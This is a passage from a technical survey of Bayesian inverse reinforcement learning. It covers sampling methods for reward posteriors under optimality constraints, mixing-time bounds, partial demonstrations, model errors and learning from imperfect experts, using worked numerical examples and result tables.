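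Changing coordinates also helps. *MC² Mixed Integer and Linear Programming* (2025) recommends transforming correlated normal variables into independent ones before Gibbs sampling, which removes the correlation that comes from the prior. The truncated Gibbs steps may still explore the region slowly, as the narrow strip shows, even though they respect the constraints and the paper says they handle the resulting dependence "naturally". In that case the observer should choose coordinates that suit both the region and the prior, such as b + c and b − c.

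With a Gaussian prior, a chain can also move along curves. Adams and colleagues use elliptical slice sampling, which shifts the prior to mean zero if necessary and draws a second point v from it. The current point r and v define an ellipse, r cos θ + v sin θ. The inequalities cut the ellipse into arcs, and the observer picks an angle uniformly from the arcs inside the region, so no draw is rejected.

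Suppose the chain is at (0.5, 0) and v is (0, 1). The ellipse passes through the points (0.5 cos θ, sin θ). The condition b ≥ 0 limits θ to between −90 and 90 degrees, and b ≥ c lowers the upper limit to 26.6 degrees. A draw of −30 degrees moves the chain to (0.43, −0.5), changing both rewards at once.

*Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014) describes a related method by Pakman and Paninski. The method treats the current reward as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random velocity and computes its path exactly. When the particle reaches the boundary set by an inequality, it bounces off. Pakman and Paninski recommend a travel time of π/2. If there were no boundaries, the particle would go a quarter of the way round an ellipse in this time and end at a point independent of its starting point.

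### Sampling values and advantages instead

The coordinates V and A can make sampling much easier. If the observer's prior is uniform over a box in these coordinates, the observer can draw each value and each advantage independently within its limits and compute the rewards from them, without a Markov chain.

For example, in the three-state environment with a separate reward for each action at A, suppose the draws for the values of A, B and C are 0.6, −1 and 0.4, and the advantages of staying and of going to C are −0.3 and −0.2. The reward for going to B is then 0.6 − 0.5 × (−1) = 1.1. The same formula gives 0 for staying and 0.2 for going to C, and the rewards for each step at B and C are −0.5 and 0.2. The agent gets a negative reward for each step at B, but the reward for going there is large enough that going to B is still optimal.

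A Gaussian prior on the rewards gives a Gaussian prior on the state values V and the advantages A, because the conversion is linear. The optimality conditions apply only to the advantages, so the observer can sample those first, subject to all of them being non-positive, and then draw V from its normal distribution conditional on them. With 10 states and 4 actions, only 30 of the 40 coordinates, the advantages, need a Markov chain.

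Z is therefore also the probability that a set of correlated normal variables are all negative, called an orthant probability. With independent standard normal b and c, the advantages of staying and of going to C are −0.5b and c − b. Their correlation is 0.71, so the earlier formula 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π) gives Z = 3/8, which is the wedge's share of a full turn.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea with a soft likelihood. Its sampler, ValueWalk, proposes the action values and computes the reward from them with one matrix multiplication, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, proposes a reward and then has to solve the environment to find the optimal action values. The volume factor in ValueWalk's change of variables is a determinant that changes only when the optimal policy does.

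They timed the samplers on grids of three sizes, using a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Like ValueWalk, one version of PolicyWalk used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the density to make longer moves. The table gives seconds per effective sample, the time needed to get as much information as one independent draw provides.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
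|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, better moves made PolicyWalk about 13 times as fast, and ValueWalk, which samples values instead of rewards, was another 24 times as fast. An observer who uses the hard likelihood and knows the whole policy gets much of this second speedup without ValueWalk, because checking a candidate reward takes only a matrix multiplication. The volume factor is also constant throughout the region. ValueWalk's advantage is larger when the observer allows for mistakes and different candidates can have different optimal policies.

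The same experiment shows why to be careful with faster approximations. AVRIL, an earlier method, fits a normal distribution to each reward. On the smallest grid, its distributions were far too narrow in some states, and the true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe square were extremely unlikely under them. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this mainly to AVRIL's use of a single estimate for the action values. The original AVRIL was also at a disadvantage because it had no model of the environment. Even without these problems, a symmetric normal distribution would have the wrong shape for many truncated priors, because cutting off a distribution near its peak makes it asymmetric.

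### How many steps are enough

Successive points of a Markov chain are close together, and the first ones depend on the starting point. Mathematicians have proved bounds on how long this dependence lasts, and several of the best bounds date from August and September 2026. Below, n is the number of unknown rewards.

*Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) proves that, for a uniform distribution over a convex region containing a ball of radius 1, the number of hit-and-run steps grows at most like n² log n times the largest variance of the distribution in any direction. For Gibbs sampling with a randomly chosen axis, the bound has n³ in place of n². Both bounds depend only on the logarithm of the distance between the starting distribution and the target, so a poor start adds few steps. The variance has a larger effect, so a long, narrow region can need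 many steps.

*Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026) obtains a slightly smaller power of log n for regions scaled to have variance 1 in every direction. The proof requires a warm start, meaning the starting density is at most a fixed multiple of the target density everywhere, so it doesn't cover a chain that starts at a single point. Zhang extends the result to densities that rise or fall exponentially along one direction. Neither theorem covers a Gaussian prior, but older results cover log-concave densities, which include truncated Gaussians.

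Hit-and-run needs fewer steps than Gibbs sampling, but it isn't necessarily faster. Laddha (2020), in *Convergence of Gibbs Sampling*, points out that a Gibbs step takes time proportional to n, compared with n² for a step in a general direction. Changing one reward involves only one column of the inequality matrix, whereas moving in a random direction involves all of them. If the number of inequalities is proportional to n, both methods take time proportional to about n⁴ under Kook and Vempala's bounds.

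These bounds can also be very pessimistic. *A Tale of Two Walks* (2026) shows that Gibbs sampling needs only about n log n steps on a standard simplex, where the coordinates are non-negative and sum to at most one. Kook and Vempala's general bound for the same shape is n³ log n, which is 1,600 times as many steps for 40 unknowns if the constants are equal. But an observer who puts a uniform prior on a simplex of rewards can't assume the faster bound applies, because the part of the simplex that satisfies the optimality inequalities is usually not a simplex itself.

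For narrow regions, a Dikin walk may be the better choice. It proposes a normally distributed step whose size in each direction depends on how close the boundaries set by the inequalities are. If the proposed point is inside the region, the walk accepts it with a probability that corrects for the difference in step size between the current and proposed points. Stretching or squeezing the region changes the steps in the same way, so narrowness alone doesn't slow the walk.

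The original Dikin walk needs about mn steps from a warm start, where m is the number of inequalities, so redundant inequalities increase this bound. *On two proofs of d² mixing of weighted Dikin walks* (Chen and Kook, 2026) proves a bound of about n² steps for versions that give the inequalities different weights, for uniform and exponential densities. An earlier argument for this bound had a gap. With 10 states, 4 actions and a box on the rewards, n is 40 and m is 110 (30 optimality inequalities and 80 limits from the box), so mn is 4,400 and n² is 1,600. But each step takes more computation than a hit-and-run step, because the walk recomputes a matrix that depends on its position.

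These bounds leave out constant factors that may be large, so the observer can't use them to decide when to stop and still has to check the output. Robert suggests following several averages until they all settle, and mentions Gelman and Rubin's advice to run the chain from very different starting points. Their statistic, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. Bajgar and colleagues reached an R-hat of 1.01 or less for every reward with 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps. They collected a million samples for the basic PolicyWalk because its successive points were much more strongly correlated.

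Monitoring differences such as b − c as well as the individual rewards is useful, because the agent's choices depend on the differences. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and the rewards have no limits, there is also an exact check: the average of rᵀΣ^(-1)r must equal n, because restricting the prior leaves the distribution of scale unchanged. In the three-state example with independent standard normal rewards, the samples of b² + c² should average 2. A chain can pass this test and still have missed some directions, but one that fails it hasn't run long enough or contains an error.

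### The average reward

With a uniform prior on the box, the observer can find the average in the three-state example without sampling. The wedge consists of a square with area 1 and centre (1/2, −1/2), and a triangle with area 1/2 and centre (2/3, 1/3). Weighting the centres by area gives

b = (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) / (3/2) = 5/9

c = (1 × (−1/2) + 1/2 × 1/3) / (3/2) = −2/9

With independent standard normal rewards and no box, the average is about (0.91, −0.38), which is on the line that bisects the wedge, 0.98 from the origin.

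In larger problems, the observer averages the samples. The error of this average is roughly the standard deviation of a reward divided by the square root of the effective number of samples. In the uniform case, c has a standard deviation of 0.48, so a thousand independent samples would give its average with an error of about 0.015.

The average reward lies in the region because the optimality conditions are linear inequalities, which averaging preserves. If an inequality is strict with positive probability, it is also strict for the average. Unlike the MAP reward, the average is therefore guaranteed to make the expert's policy strictly better than every alternative when the region has an interior and the prior has a density, except where two actions are equivalent under all rewards.

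Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Choi and Kim's objection that the optimal policy for the average reward may contradict the expert's behaviour. The objection applies to soft likelihoods, which leave some probability on rewards that make the expert's choice a mistake. Suppose such a posterior gives probability 0.9 to the pair (1, 0.9) and 0.1 to (0, 5). The average is (0.9, 1.31), so an agent that maximises it goes to C, although B is the better choice with probability 0.9. Under the hard likelihood, the second pair has probability zero and the average can't contradict the expert in this way.

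The table compares the three summaries for the three-state example with independent standard normal rewards.

| Summary | Computation | Result | Best action at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP reward | one quadratic program | (0, 0) | all three tie |
| Average | exact in small cases, otherwise the mean of many samples | (0.91, −0.38) | go to B |
| Samples | rejection for small problems, a Markov chain for larger ones | a list of pairs, about a third of them with c > 0 | go to B for every pair |

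In most problems, finding the average takes as much computation as drawing the samples, since the observer usually computes it from them. The average is useful on its own when the observer has to choose a policy, because expected return is linear in the reward. But the average of −0.38 for c doesn't show the one-in-three chance that C is better than staying at A, and the observer needs the samples to see it.

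## When part of the behaviour or the environment is unknown

The matrix form of the inequalities requires the expert's action in every state and the probability of every transition. An observer working from recordings often has neither. Missing actions can change the shape of the region of allowed rewards, and errors in the transition probabilities move its boundaries.

### Unseen choices can make the region non-convex

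Suppose that in the three-state example the agent must move from B to either X or Y, where it stays forever and receives a reward at every step, x in X and y in Y. A, B and C give no reward. The observer sees the expert go from A to B, and then the recording stops.

Staying at A and going to C are both worth zero, so going to B was optimal exactly when the better road out of B is worth at least zero, or max(x, y) ≥ 0. The pairs (1, −3) and (−3, 1) both satisfy this, because the expert could have gone on to X in the first case and to Y in the second. Their midpoint, (−1, −1), does not, because both roads then lead to a loss. The region is therefore not convex.

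The set of rewards that make the observed actions optimal is a union of two cones, one for each completion of the policy. An expert who would go on to X needs x ≥ 0 and x ≥ y, and an expert who would go on to Y needs y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Each cone is a 135-degree wedge like the earlier one, and together they cover three quarters of the plane. With m unseen states and A actions, there are up to A^m completions. Every reward that makes the observed actions optimal is in at least one of the cones, because some optimal policy for that reward agrees with the expert in every observed state.

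Several earlier results fail here because they depend on convexity. If the prior is normal with mean (−1, −1) and equal variances, the restricted density has two equally high peaks, at (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and a single quadratic program can't find both. The average reward can also fall outside the region. If an observer gives probability 1/2 to each of (1, −3) and (−3, 1), the average is (−1, −1), under which the expert should not have gone to B.

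### When the missing choices do no harm

If the junction is instead at C and B still gives reward b forever, an agent that goes to C waits one extra step for its permanent reward. The expert's move to B therefore implies that b ≥ 0 and b ≥ max(x, y)/2. The second condition means that both b ≥ x/2 and b ≥ y/2, so the region is convex even though the observer never saw what the expert would do at C.

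The constraint on the reward depends on which side of the inequality the unseen choice affects. The best value available at a junction is the maximum of several linear functions of the reward. If the expert passed the junction over, the value of the option it took must be at least as large as every one of these functions, so the reward must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the expert went to the junction, only one of the functions has to be large enough, so the allowed rewards form a union of sets, one for each function.

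The region is convex if the observed states include every state the expert can reach from the start and the observer requires optimality only from the start. Under these conditions, the expert's value is linear in the reward, so the occupancy form of the inequalities applies. Lazzati and Metelli show that the region then consists of exactly the rewards under which the expert's action is best in every state the expert reaches.

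They also give the number of recordings that an observer needs to see all of those states. Suppose a deterministic expert can reach K states, and each recording includes any given one of them with probability at least p. The probability that N recordings all miss a particular state is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−pN). To miss nothing with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

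N ≥ log(K/δ) / p

With 20 reachable states, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 120 recordings. The theorem requires each recording to have at least as many steps as the environment has states, so that the expert has time to get everywhere. In practice, p is usually unknown, and recordings that never show a rare state give no sign that it exists.

### Filling in the missing actions

If the observed states don't meet this condition, the observer can go through the completions one at a time. To find the most probable reward, the observer solves one quadratic program per completion and keeps the best answer. To find the average reward, the observer computes the average for each cone and weights it by the cone's prior probability. With 10 unseen states and 4 actions there are about a million completions, so this is practical only when few states are unseen.

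The observer can instead sample the missing actions together with the reward, but alternating between the two does not work. Suppose a sampler draws a reward with the actions fixed, then draws the actions with the reward fixed. Ties aside, a reward determines the best action in every unseen state, so the second step always returns the same actions, and the chain never leaves its first cone.

Rejection sampling still works when the observer has seen only part of the expert's policy. The observer draws a reward from the prior, computes the optimal policy for it, and keeps the draw if that policy matches the expert's actions in the observed states. Draws are accepted more often when the observer has seen fewer states. With 4 actions and 5 of 10 states observed, the average acceptance rate is 1 in 1,024, compared with about 1 in a million for a complete policy. However, each draw now requires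 solving for an optimal policy, whereas a matrix multiplication is enough when the expert's policy is complete.

A sampler that works with values and advantages can also propose a new action for an unseen state. It must then include the volume factor |det(I − γP_π)|, which cancelled when the policy was known but now depends on the actions chosen for the unseen states.

Under Lazzati and Metelli's equal-volume prior, the observer can average over all the completions without sampling. Each of the A actions in an unvisited state is best in an equal share of the region. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for each action the expert took, 0 for each other action in the states it visited, and 1/A for every action in an unvisited state.

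The remaining option is to make an assumption about the missing actions. Qiao and Beling suggest averaging the transition probabilities over all actions in each unobserved state, an approach they call naive. This treats the expert as optimal in the observed states and as choosing at random in the others.

With the junction at B, the averaged value of the two roads is proportional to x + y, so the condition becomes x + y ≥ 0. The region is convex again, but it no longer contains (1, −3) or (−3, 1). Within the box from −1 to 1, it covers 1/2 of the area rather than 3/4. With the junction at C, averaging makes the region too large. It allows b = 0 with x = 1 and y = −3, although an optimal expert would then have gone to C and on to X. The observer also has to drop the optimality conditions for the unobserved states, as with any policy entry that the expert didn't supply.

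### What a demonstration reveals

Brown and Niekum compare the region for a complete policy with the region for a single demonstration on their six-cell grid. The complete policy implies that w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0, where w0 is the weight for stepping on a white cell and w1 is the weight for the grey cell. A demonstration that avoids the grey cell without a detour implies only that w1 ≤ w0 ≤ 0, so grey might be no worse than white. Its region is a wedge of 45 degrees, compared with about 21.5 degrees for the complete policy. If the demonstration had started in the top right corner, where avoiding grey takes two extra moves, the two regions would have been identical.

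Their formula for a demonstration's region still uses the complete policy. For each alternative the expert passed over, it calculates the return from taking that alternative and then following the expert's policy. This suits their setting, in which a teacher who knows the whole policy chooses what to show a learner. An observer who has only the demonstration can't calculate this region, and the region can include rewards that the demonstration rules out. Suppose the junction is at C and the expert would have gone on to X from there. The formula then compares b only with x, so it allows rewards where y is large enough to make going to B a mistake.

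A demonstration can also make an observer falsely certain if the observer measures uncertainty by the volume of the set of possible reward weights, as Cakmak and Lopes's method does. With eight features, as in Brown and Niekum's test of that method, a single tie reduces the volume to zero but leaves seven dimensions of possible weights.

When an expert is teaching, their choice of demonstration is also evidence about the reward. Brown and Niekum describe a row of orange, white and black cells and a single demonstration consistent with several policies. A standard Bayesian learner gives all of these policies the same likelihood. Their algorithm also takes into account whether a good teacher with a given reward would have picked this demonstration. A teacher who always preferred black would have started at the left end and walked to the right end. Since this teacher didn't, the algorithm favours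 rewards that are equal for orange and black and lower for white. This inference relies on the assumption that the expert is teaching, which is usually false for a driver who happens to be filmed.

Brown and Niekum compared several ways for a learner to choose which state to ask the expert about next, using 100 random grids of 100 cells each. Asking about the state where the expert's action was most uncertain did no better than asking at random once the number of questions grew. Asking about the state where the learner's current policy risked the largest loss came close to their benchmark, a near-optimal sequence chosen by a teacher who knew the answers.

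### Errors in the transition probabilities tilt the boundaries

In the original example, suppose the road to B now succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent at C. The expert's move to B still shows that b ≥ c, and also that the gamble is at least as good as staying, so qb + (1 − q)c ≥ 0.

If q is really 0.9, ten recorded trips would all succeed with probability 0.35, and an observer who saw ten successes might conclude that q = 1. The second condition would then be b ≥ 0 instead of b ≥ −c/9. Both boundaries pass through the origin, at an angle of about 6 degrees to each other. The observer would therefore accept the pair (0.05, −1), under which the expert would have stayed at A.

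Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* that for each reward in the true region, the estimated region contains a reward whose distance from it depends on the errors in the policy and the transition probabilities. However, that second reward might lie outside the box from −1 to 1. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) removed this weakness for tasks with a fixed number of steps in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

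They measure the distance between two regions by the Hausdorff distance. To compute it, take the reward in either region that is farthest from the other region, and measure how far away it is. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. The theorem states that the distance between the true and estimated regions is at most

2ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the number of steps remaining times the error there. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in the transition probabilities, plus 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the expert ever uses the action.

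To derive the bound, we take a reward in the true region, keep its values V and advantages A, and rebuild it with the estimated probabilities. If the observer is right about which actions the expert uses, the rebuilt reward makes the expert optimal in the estimated environment. It differs from the original only through the error in the expected next value, which is at most ρ. Dividing the rebuilt reward by 1 + ρ brings it back inside the box. The changes from rebuilding and rescaling together give the bound.

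In a task of 10 steps where each set of transition probabilities has a total error of 0.01, ρ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.18. One mistake about which actions the expert uses at the first step raises the bound to 1.82, which is close to 2, the most that any two rewards in the box can differ. How often the expert uses an action makes no difference, because an optimal expert uses only optimal actions.

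The theorem requires a separate reward for each state, action and step. If rewards depend only on the state, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can change the region substantially. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, the expert's action leads to a good state with probability slightly over 1/2 and otherwise to a bad one, while the alternative leads to each with probability 1/2. The expert's choice implies that the good state's reward is at least as high as the bad state's. If the observer estimates the first probability as slightly under 1/2, the inequality reverses. The true rewards might be 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one, but the nearest pair in the estimated region is (0, 0), however small the error.

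The inequality reverses because its coefficients are differences between the two actions' probabilities, and here those differences are no larger than the error. When actions have their own rewards, a small bonus for the expert's action offsets the error. Metelli and colleagues find the same kind of jump when the reward must be the same at every step, and when the observer requires a minimum margin. Requiring a margin therefore makes the region sensitive to errors in the model.

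*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to the wrong policy, unless the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. In the earlier shaping example, the changes to B's rewards cancel when γ = 0.5, but make going to B worth 0.08 more when γ = 0.51. Shaping a hundred times as large raises that gain to 8, so limiting the size of the rewards also limits the effect.

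### How much data the region requires

Metelli and colleagues also ask how many samples an observer needs to estimate the whole region to within ε with probability 1 − δ. They let the observer query both the environment and the expert in any state. For H steps, S states and A actions, every method needs a number of samples that grows at least like

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression equals about 52 million before any constant factor. Halving ε quadruples it.

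Lazzati and colleagues tried to avoid the dependence on the number of states, because it makes the task infeasible in large environments, by assuming that both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Even then, the number of queries to the expert must grow at least in proportion to the number of states. But if the observer already knows the expert's policy, about (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploring the environment are enough, regardless of the number of states. So under this assumption, not knowing the expert's policy is a bigger obstacle than not knowing the environment.

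The CATY-IRL algorithm judges how compatible a candidate reward is with the demonstrations, instead of estimating the region of rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. It bases this on how close the expert's return comes to the best possible return under that reward. The observer can estimate the expert's return without knowing the expert's action in every state, and with linear features the number of samples needed no longer depends on the number of states. This suits an observer who draws candidates from a prior and tests each one.

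Poiani and colleagues later extended the lower bounds to observers who also see experts known to be suboptimal. Lazzati and Metelli's average reward can be computed without transition probabilities, because it depends only on which states and actions the expert visited. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the observer choose which of several environments to watch the expert in. The worst loss across these environments falls in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. Within one round, demonstrations beyond a certain number do not improve the bound, because the environment limits what the observer can learn in that round. Some error may remain in an environment outside the set, however long the observer watches the expert within the set.

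### Learning the environment from the expert's choices

An observer who is unsure of the environment can put a prior on its transition probabilities as well as on the reward. The expert's behaviour then provides evidence about both. Suppose the road to B is equally likely to succeed always or only half the time, and b and c are uniform between −1 and 1. Going to B is optimal in 3/8 of the box if the road is reliable and in 1/4 if it is not. After seeing the expert go to B, the observer should assign probability 0.6 to the reliable road. Drawing the environment from its original distribution, and then a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in that environment, would wrongly leave this probability at 0.5.

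Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, study the case where the observer knows the reward and wants to infer the transition probabilities, the reverse of the usual problem. They are motivated by medicine, where doctors can often say which outcomes are good but not how a patient will respond to an untried treatment. If a competent doctor chose one treatment over another, the chosen treatment was probably more likely to lead to a good outcome.

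The method starts with the usual posterior over transition probabilities, computed from counts of the recorded transitions, and excludes transition probabilities that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour. The expert may take any action whose value is within ε of the best, so all the actions the expert uses in a state must have values within ε of each other, and every unused action must be worth at least ε less than each of them. The 2023 version assumed a known expert policy and enforced these conditions by rejection sampling.

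Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, dropped that assumption and found that rejection sampling discarded nearly every draw. The conditions are also harder to handle than those on rewards, because the unknown probabilities appear inside the inverse matrix and the inequalities are no longer linear. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Find a starting point with a series of quadratic programs. Each one looks for probabilities close to the observed frequencies, using a fixed policy and fixed transition probabilities in the inverse matrix so that the conditions become linear. The conditions accumulate until the solution satisfies the original ones.
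2. Convert the probabilities into variables that can take any value, and give the current point a random momentum.
3. Move in small steps. After each step, compute the optimal policy and check the conditions. If one fails, reflect the momentum off its boundary.
4. Reject the move if it ends outside the permitted region.

This sampler rejected between 20% and 60% of its moves. In states missing from the data, it uses the best action under the current probabilities, so it samples the missing actions together with the environment.

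The tests used a grid of 25 states and ten random environments of 15 states, with only a few short recordings each time. The table gives the share of states in which the resulting policy chose a near-optimal action, first for the original reward and then for a new one.

| Method | Grid | Grid, new reward | Random | Random, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 37% | 39% | 43% | 46% |
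| Posterior without conditions | 38% | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| Earlier method with a soft likelihood | 65% | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| Single estimate with conditions | 65% | 51% | 76% | 50% |
| Posterior with conditions | 78% | 64% | 75% | 38% |

The conditions helped a great deal with the original reward. With a new reward the results were mixed, and in the random environments the restricted posterior did worse than simple frequencies. On the grid, the sampled probabilities were hardly closer to the truth than samples from the posterior without conditions. The expert's choices mainly show which actions are good for the expert's own goal, and a new goal may depend on other transitions. The restricted posterior took about four hours to compute on the grid, while the single estimate took a third of a second.

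Benac and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Its policies chose a near-optimal treatment in every state, compared with 52% for the observed frequencies. This perfect score largely follows from the conditions, which make treatments that the doctors used look better than those they didn't. If a state appears only once in the records, an equally good second treatment counts as at least ε worse because nobody recorded it.

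The posterior was more useful for warning of poor performance on the new task, which tended to occur when policies that were optimal for different samples had very different values. An observer could therefore tell in advance which new goals the data would support. The paper also describes an extension that learns the reward and the transition probabilities together. Benac and colleagues call its results comparable to those with a known reward.

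## When the expert makes mistakes

Suppose the observer in the three-state example watches the expert make ten trips from A, nine to B and one to C. Under the hard constraint, an expert who takes both actions must value them equally, so b = c ≥ 0. Within the box from −1 to 1, that leaves only the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Any prior with a density gives this segment probability zero, so the truncated prior doesn't exist.

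How often the expert makes each trip doesn't matter. One trip to B and nine to C would leave the same line, and so would a single wrong turn in a thousand trips. If the expert also stayed at A once, only b = c = 0 would remain.

### Why the posterior is undefined

The observer could try to define a posterior on the line by taking thinner and thinner strips around it, but the answer depends on the shape of the strips. Suppose the prior is uniform on the box. If the observer accepts nonnegative values of b and c that differ by at most δ, the strip has the same width all along the line, so as δ shrinks, b becomes uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. If the observer instead accepts positive pairs whose ratio c/b is within δ of 1, the strip widens in proportion to b, and the average of b approaches 2/3. Both strips shrink to the same line, and the hard constraint doesn't determine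 which one to use.

*Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning. When rewards contain no noise, the action values must satisfy exact equations, which confine the posterior to a surface with no volume. Relaxing the equations gives an ordinary density, but the relaxed posterior can put substantial probability on policies that may never reach the goal. The exact posterior rules these policies out. Relaxing a constraint to simplify the computation can therefore change the conclusions.

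A region can also have zero volume because the observer allows too few reward functions, as with the expert who always switches between two states. Giving every state–action pair its own reward fixes that case but not the ten trips, because going to B and going to C must still have equal values. An observer whose region has zero volume can therefore try a richer class of reward functions first. If the volume is still zero, the observer needs a different model of the expert.

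### Allowing a limited loss

One repair is to assume that the expert's return falls short of the best possible return by at most a tolerance ε. An expert who always goes to B falls short by max(0, b, c) − b, so the conditions become b ≥ −ε and b ≥ c − ε. These conditions shift the original wedge left by ε. With ε = 0.2, the wedge's share of the box rises from 0.375 to 0.475, and the average reward moves from (0.56, −0.22) to (0.47, −0.18).

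The expert who goes to B nine times out of ten loses max(0, b, c) − 0.9b − 0.1c. With ε = 0.05, b can exceed c by up to 0.5, but c can exceed b by only about 0.06, because the expert would then be wrong on nine trips out of ten. The allowed pairs fill 14% of the box, so the posterior exists, and it gives probability 0.9 to B being better than C. As ε shrinks to zero, the band narrows evenly along its length, so the limit is the uniform distribution on the line.

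The tolerance set is still convex with flat sides, so the earlier sampling methods still work and the expert's loss under the average reward is also at most ε. But the expert's policy may no longer be optimal under that average.

Because the set is no longer a cone, the scale of the rewards matters. With ε = 0.2, an expert who goes to B is compatible with (0.1, 0.25), where the loss is 0.15, but not with (0.4, 1), where the loss is 0.6. Yet the two pairs represent the same preferences. Every pair with both rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 is allowed whatever the expert does. The choice of ε is therefore almost arbitrary unless the observer has a firm idea of how large the rewards are.

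### Learning from several imperfect experts

Mistakes can be informative if the observer knows how much reward they lost. Poiani and colleagues study an observer who sees one optimal expert and several worse ones, such as a professional racing driver and some trainees. The observer knows a limit ξ on how much each trainee loses in any state. In the value and advantage coordinates, each trainee adds linear limits on the advantages of the actions that the trainee takes and the professional doesn't, so a trainee who drives exactly like the professional adds none.

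In the three-state example, suppose the optimal expert goes to B and a second expert, who loses at most 0.3, goes to C. Then b ≥ 0 and b − c is between 0 and 0.3. The region's share of the box falls from 37.5% to 7.5%, and the region no longer contains (1, −5), the pair that made going to C so dangerous when the road to B closed. From the second expert's inferior choice, the observer can infer that c is at least −0.3, a lower bound that the optimal expert's behaviour could never provide.

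Kim and colleagues drop the requirement for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure d_k and a declared limit ε_k on their loss, and the observer keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit. Losses here refer to the normalised return, which is 1 − γ times the value, so a loss of 0.2 in the earlier units counts as 0.1 when γ = 0.5. The best achievable return doesn't depend on who is demonstrating, so one vector v works for all of them. The earlier occupancy condition therefore changes in only one place, where a tolerance for each demonstrator replaces the equation:

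(1 − γ)μ0·v − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

The other inequalities on v stay the same.

Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the joint set. It removes some exactly when the new demonstrator's declared limit is smaller than their loss under at least one reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's occupancy that falls on state–action pairs no earlier demonstrator visited, and let n be the number of pairs already visited. The set shrinks if the declared limit is below α/n.

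The proof uses a reward of 1/n on each visited pair and 0 elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, while the new one loses α/n. In the three-state example, a demonstrator who goes to B visits two pairs, and one who goes to C visits only new pairs, so α/n is 1/2. With 400 visited pairs, α/n is at most 0.0025. The threshold is low partly because rewards on the simplex are small in a large environment.

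Two further theorems concern how closely the joint set matches the region of an optimal expert whom nobody has observed. The measure of mismatch is the most that this optimal expert could lose under any reward in the joint set. By the first theorem, the mismatch is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d* is the optimal expert's occupancy, and d and ε are the occupancy and declared limit of any one demonstrator or any weighted average of them. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. For a demonstrator who goes to B nine times in ten when B is best, this sum is 0.2. A declared limit of 0.05 would therefore guarantee a mismatch of at most 0.25, on a scale where no return exceeds 1.

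The second theorem holds even if no one is close to optimal. It relies on the fact that a demonstrator's loss equals the optimal expert's loss plus the amount by which the optimal expert beats the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator stays at A and loses at most 1 in the original units of value. Under the pair (1, 1.3), going to B is worth 1 more than staying and 0.3 less than going to C. The demonstrator would lose 1.3, more than the allowed 1, so the observer can reject this pair without seeing anyone go to B or C.

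The observer cannot rule out the pair (0.5, 1), because under it going to B beats staying by only 0.5 and the demonstrator loses exactly 1. To rule it out, the observer needs another demonstrator. The theorem requires that for every reward under which the optimal expert loses more than δ, some demonstrator is close enough to their limit for the observer to rule out that reward. Under a slightly stronger version of this condition, finitely many demonstrators are enough.

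### Tests with portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent to another cell. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal plans a route as if it weren't there. In the first test, each new demonstrator knew about one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew about them all. In the second, each demonstrator knew about a different single portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps.

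The program picked the reward in the joint set that gave the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy. The comparison method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward to all the recordings with a soft likelihood. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
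|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Joint tolerance set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Joint tolerance set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

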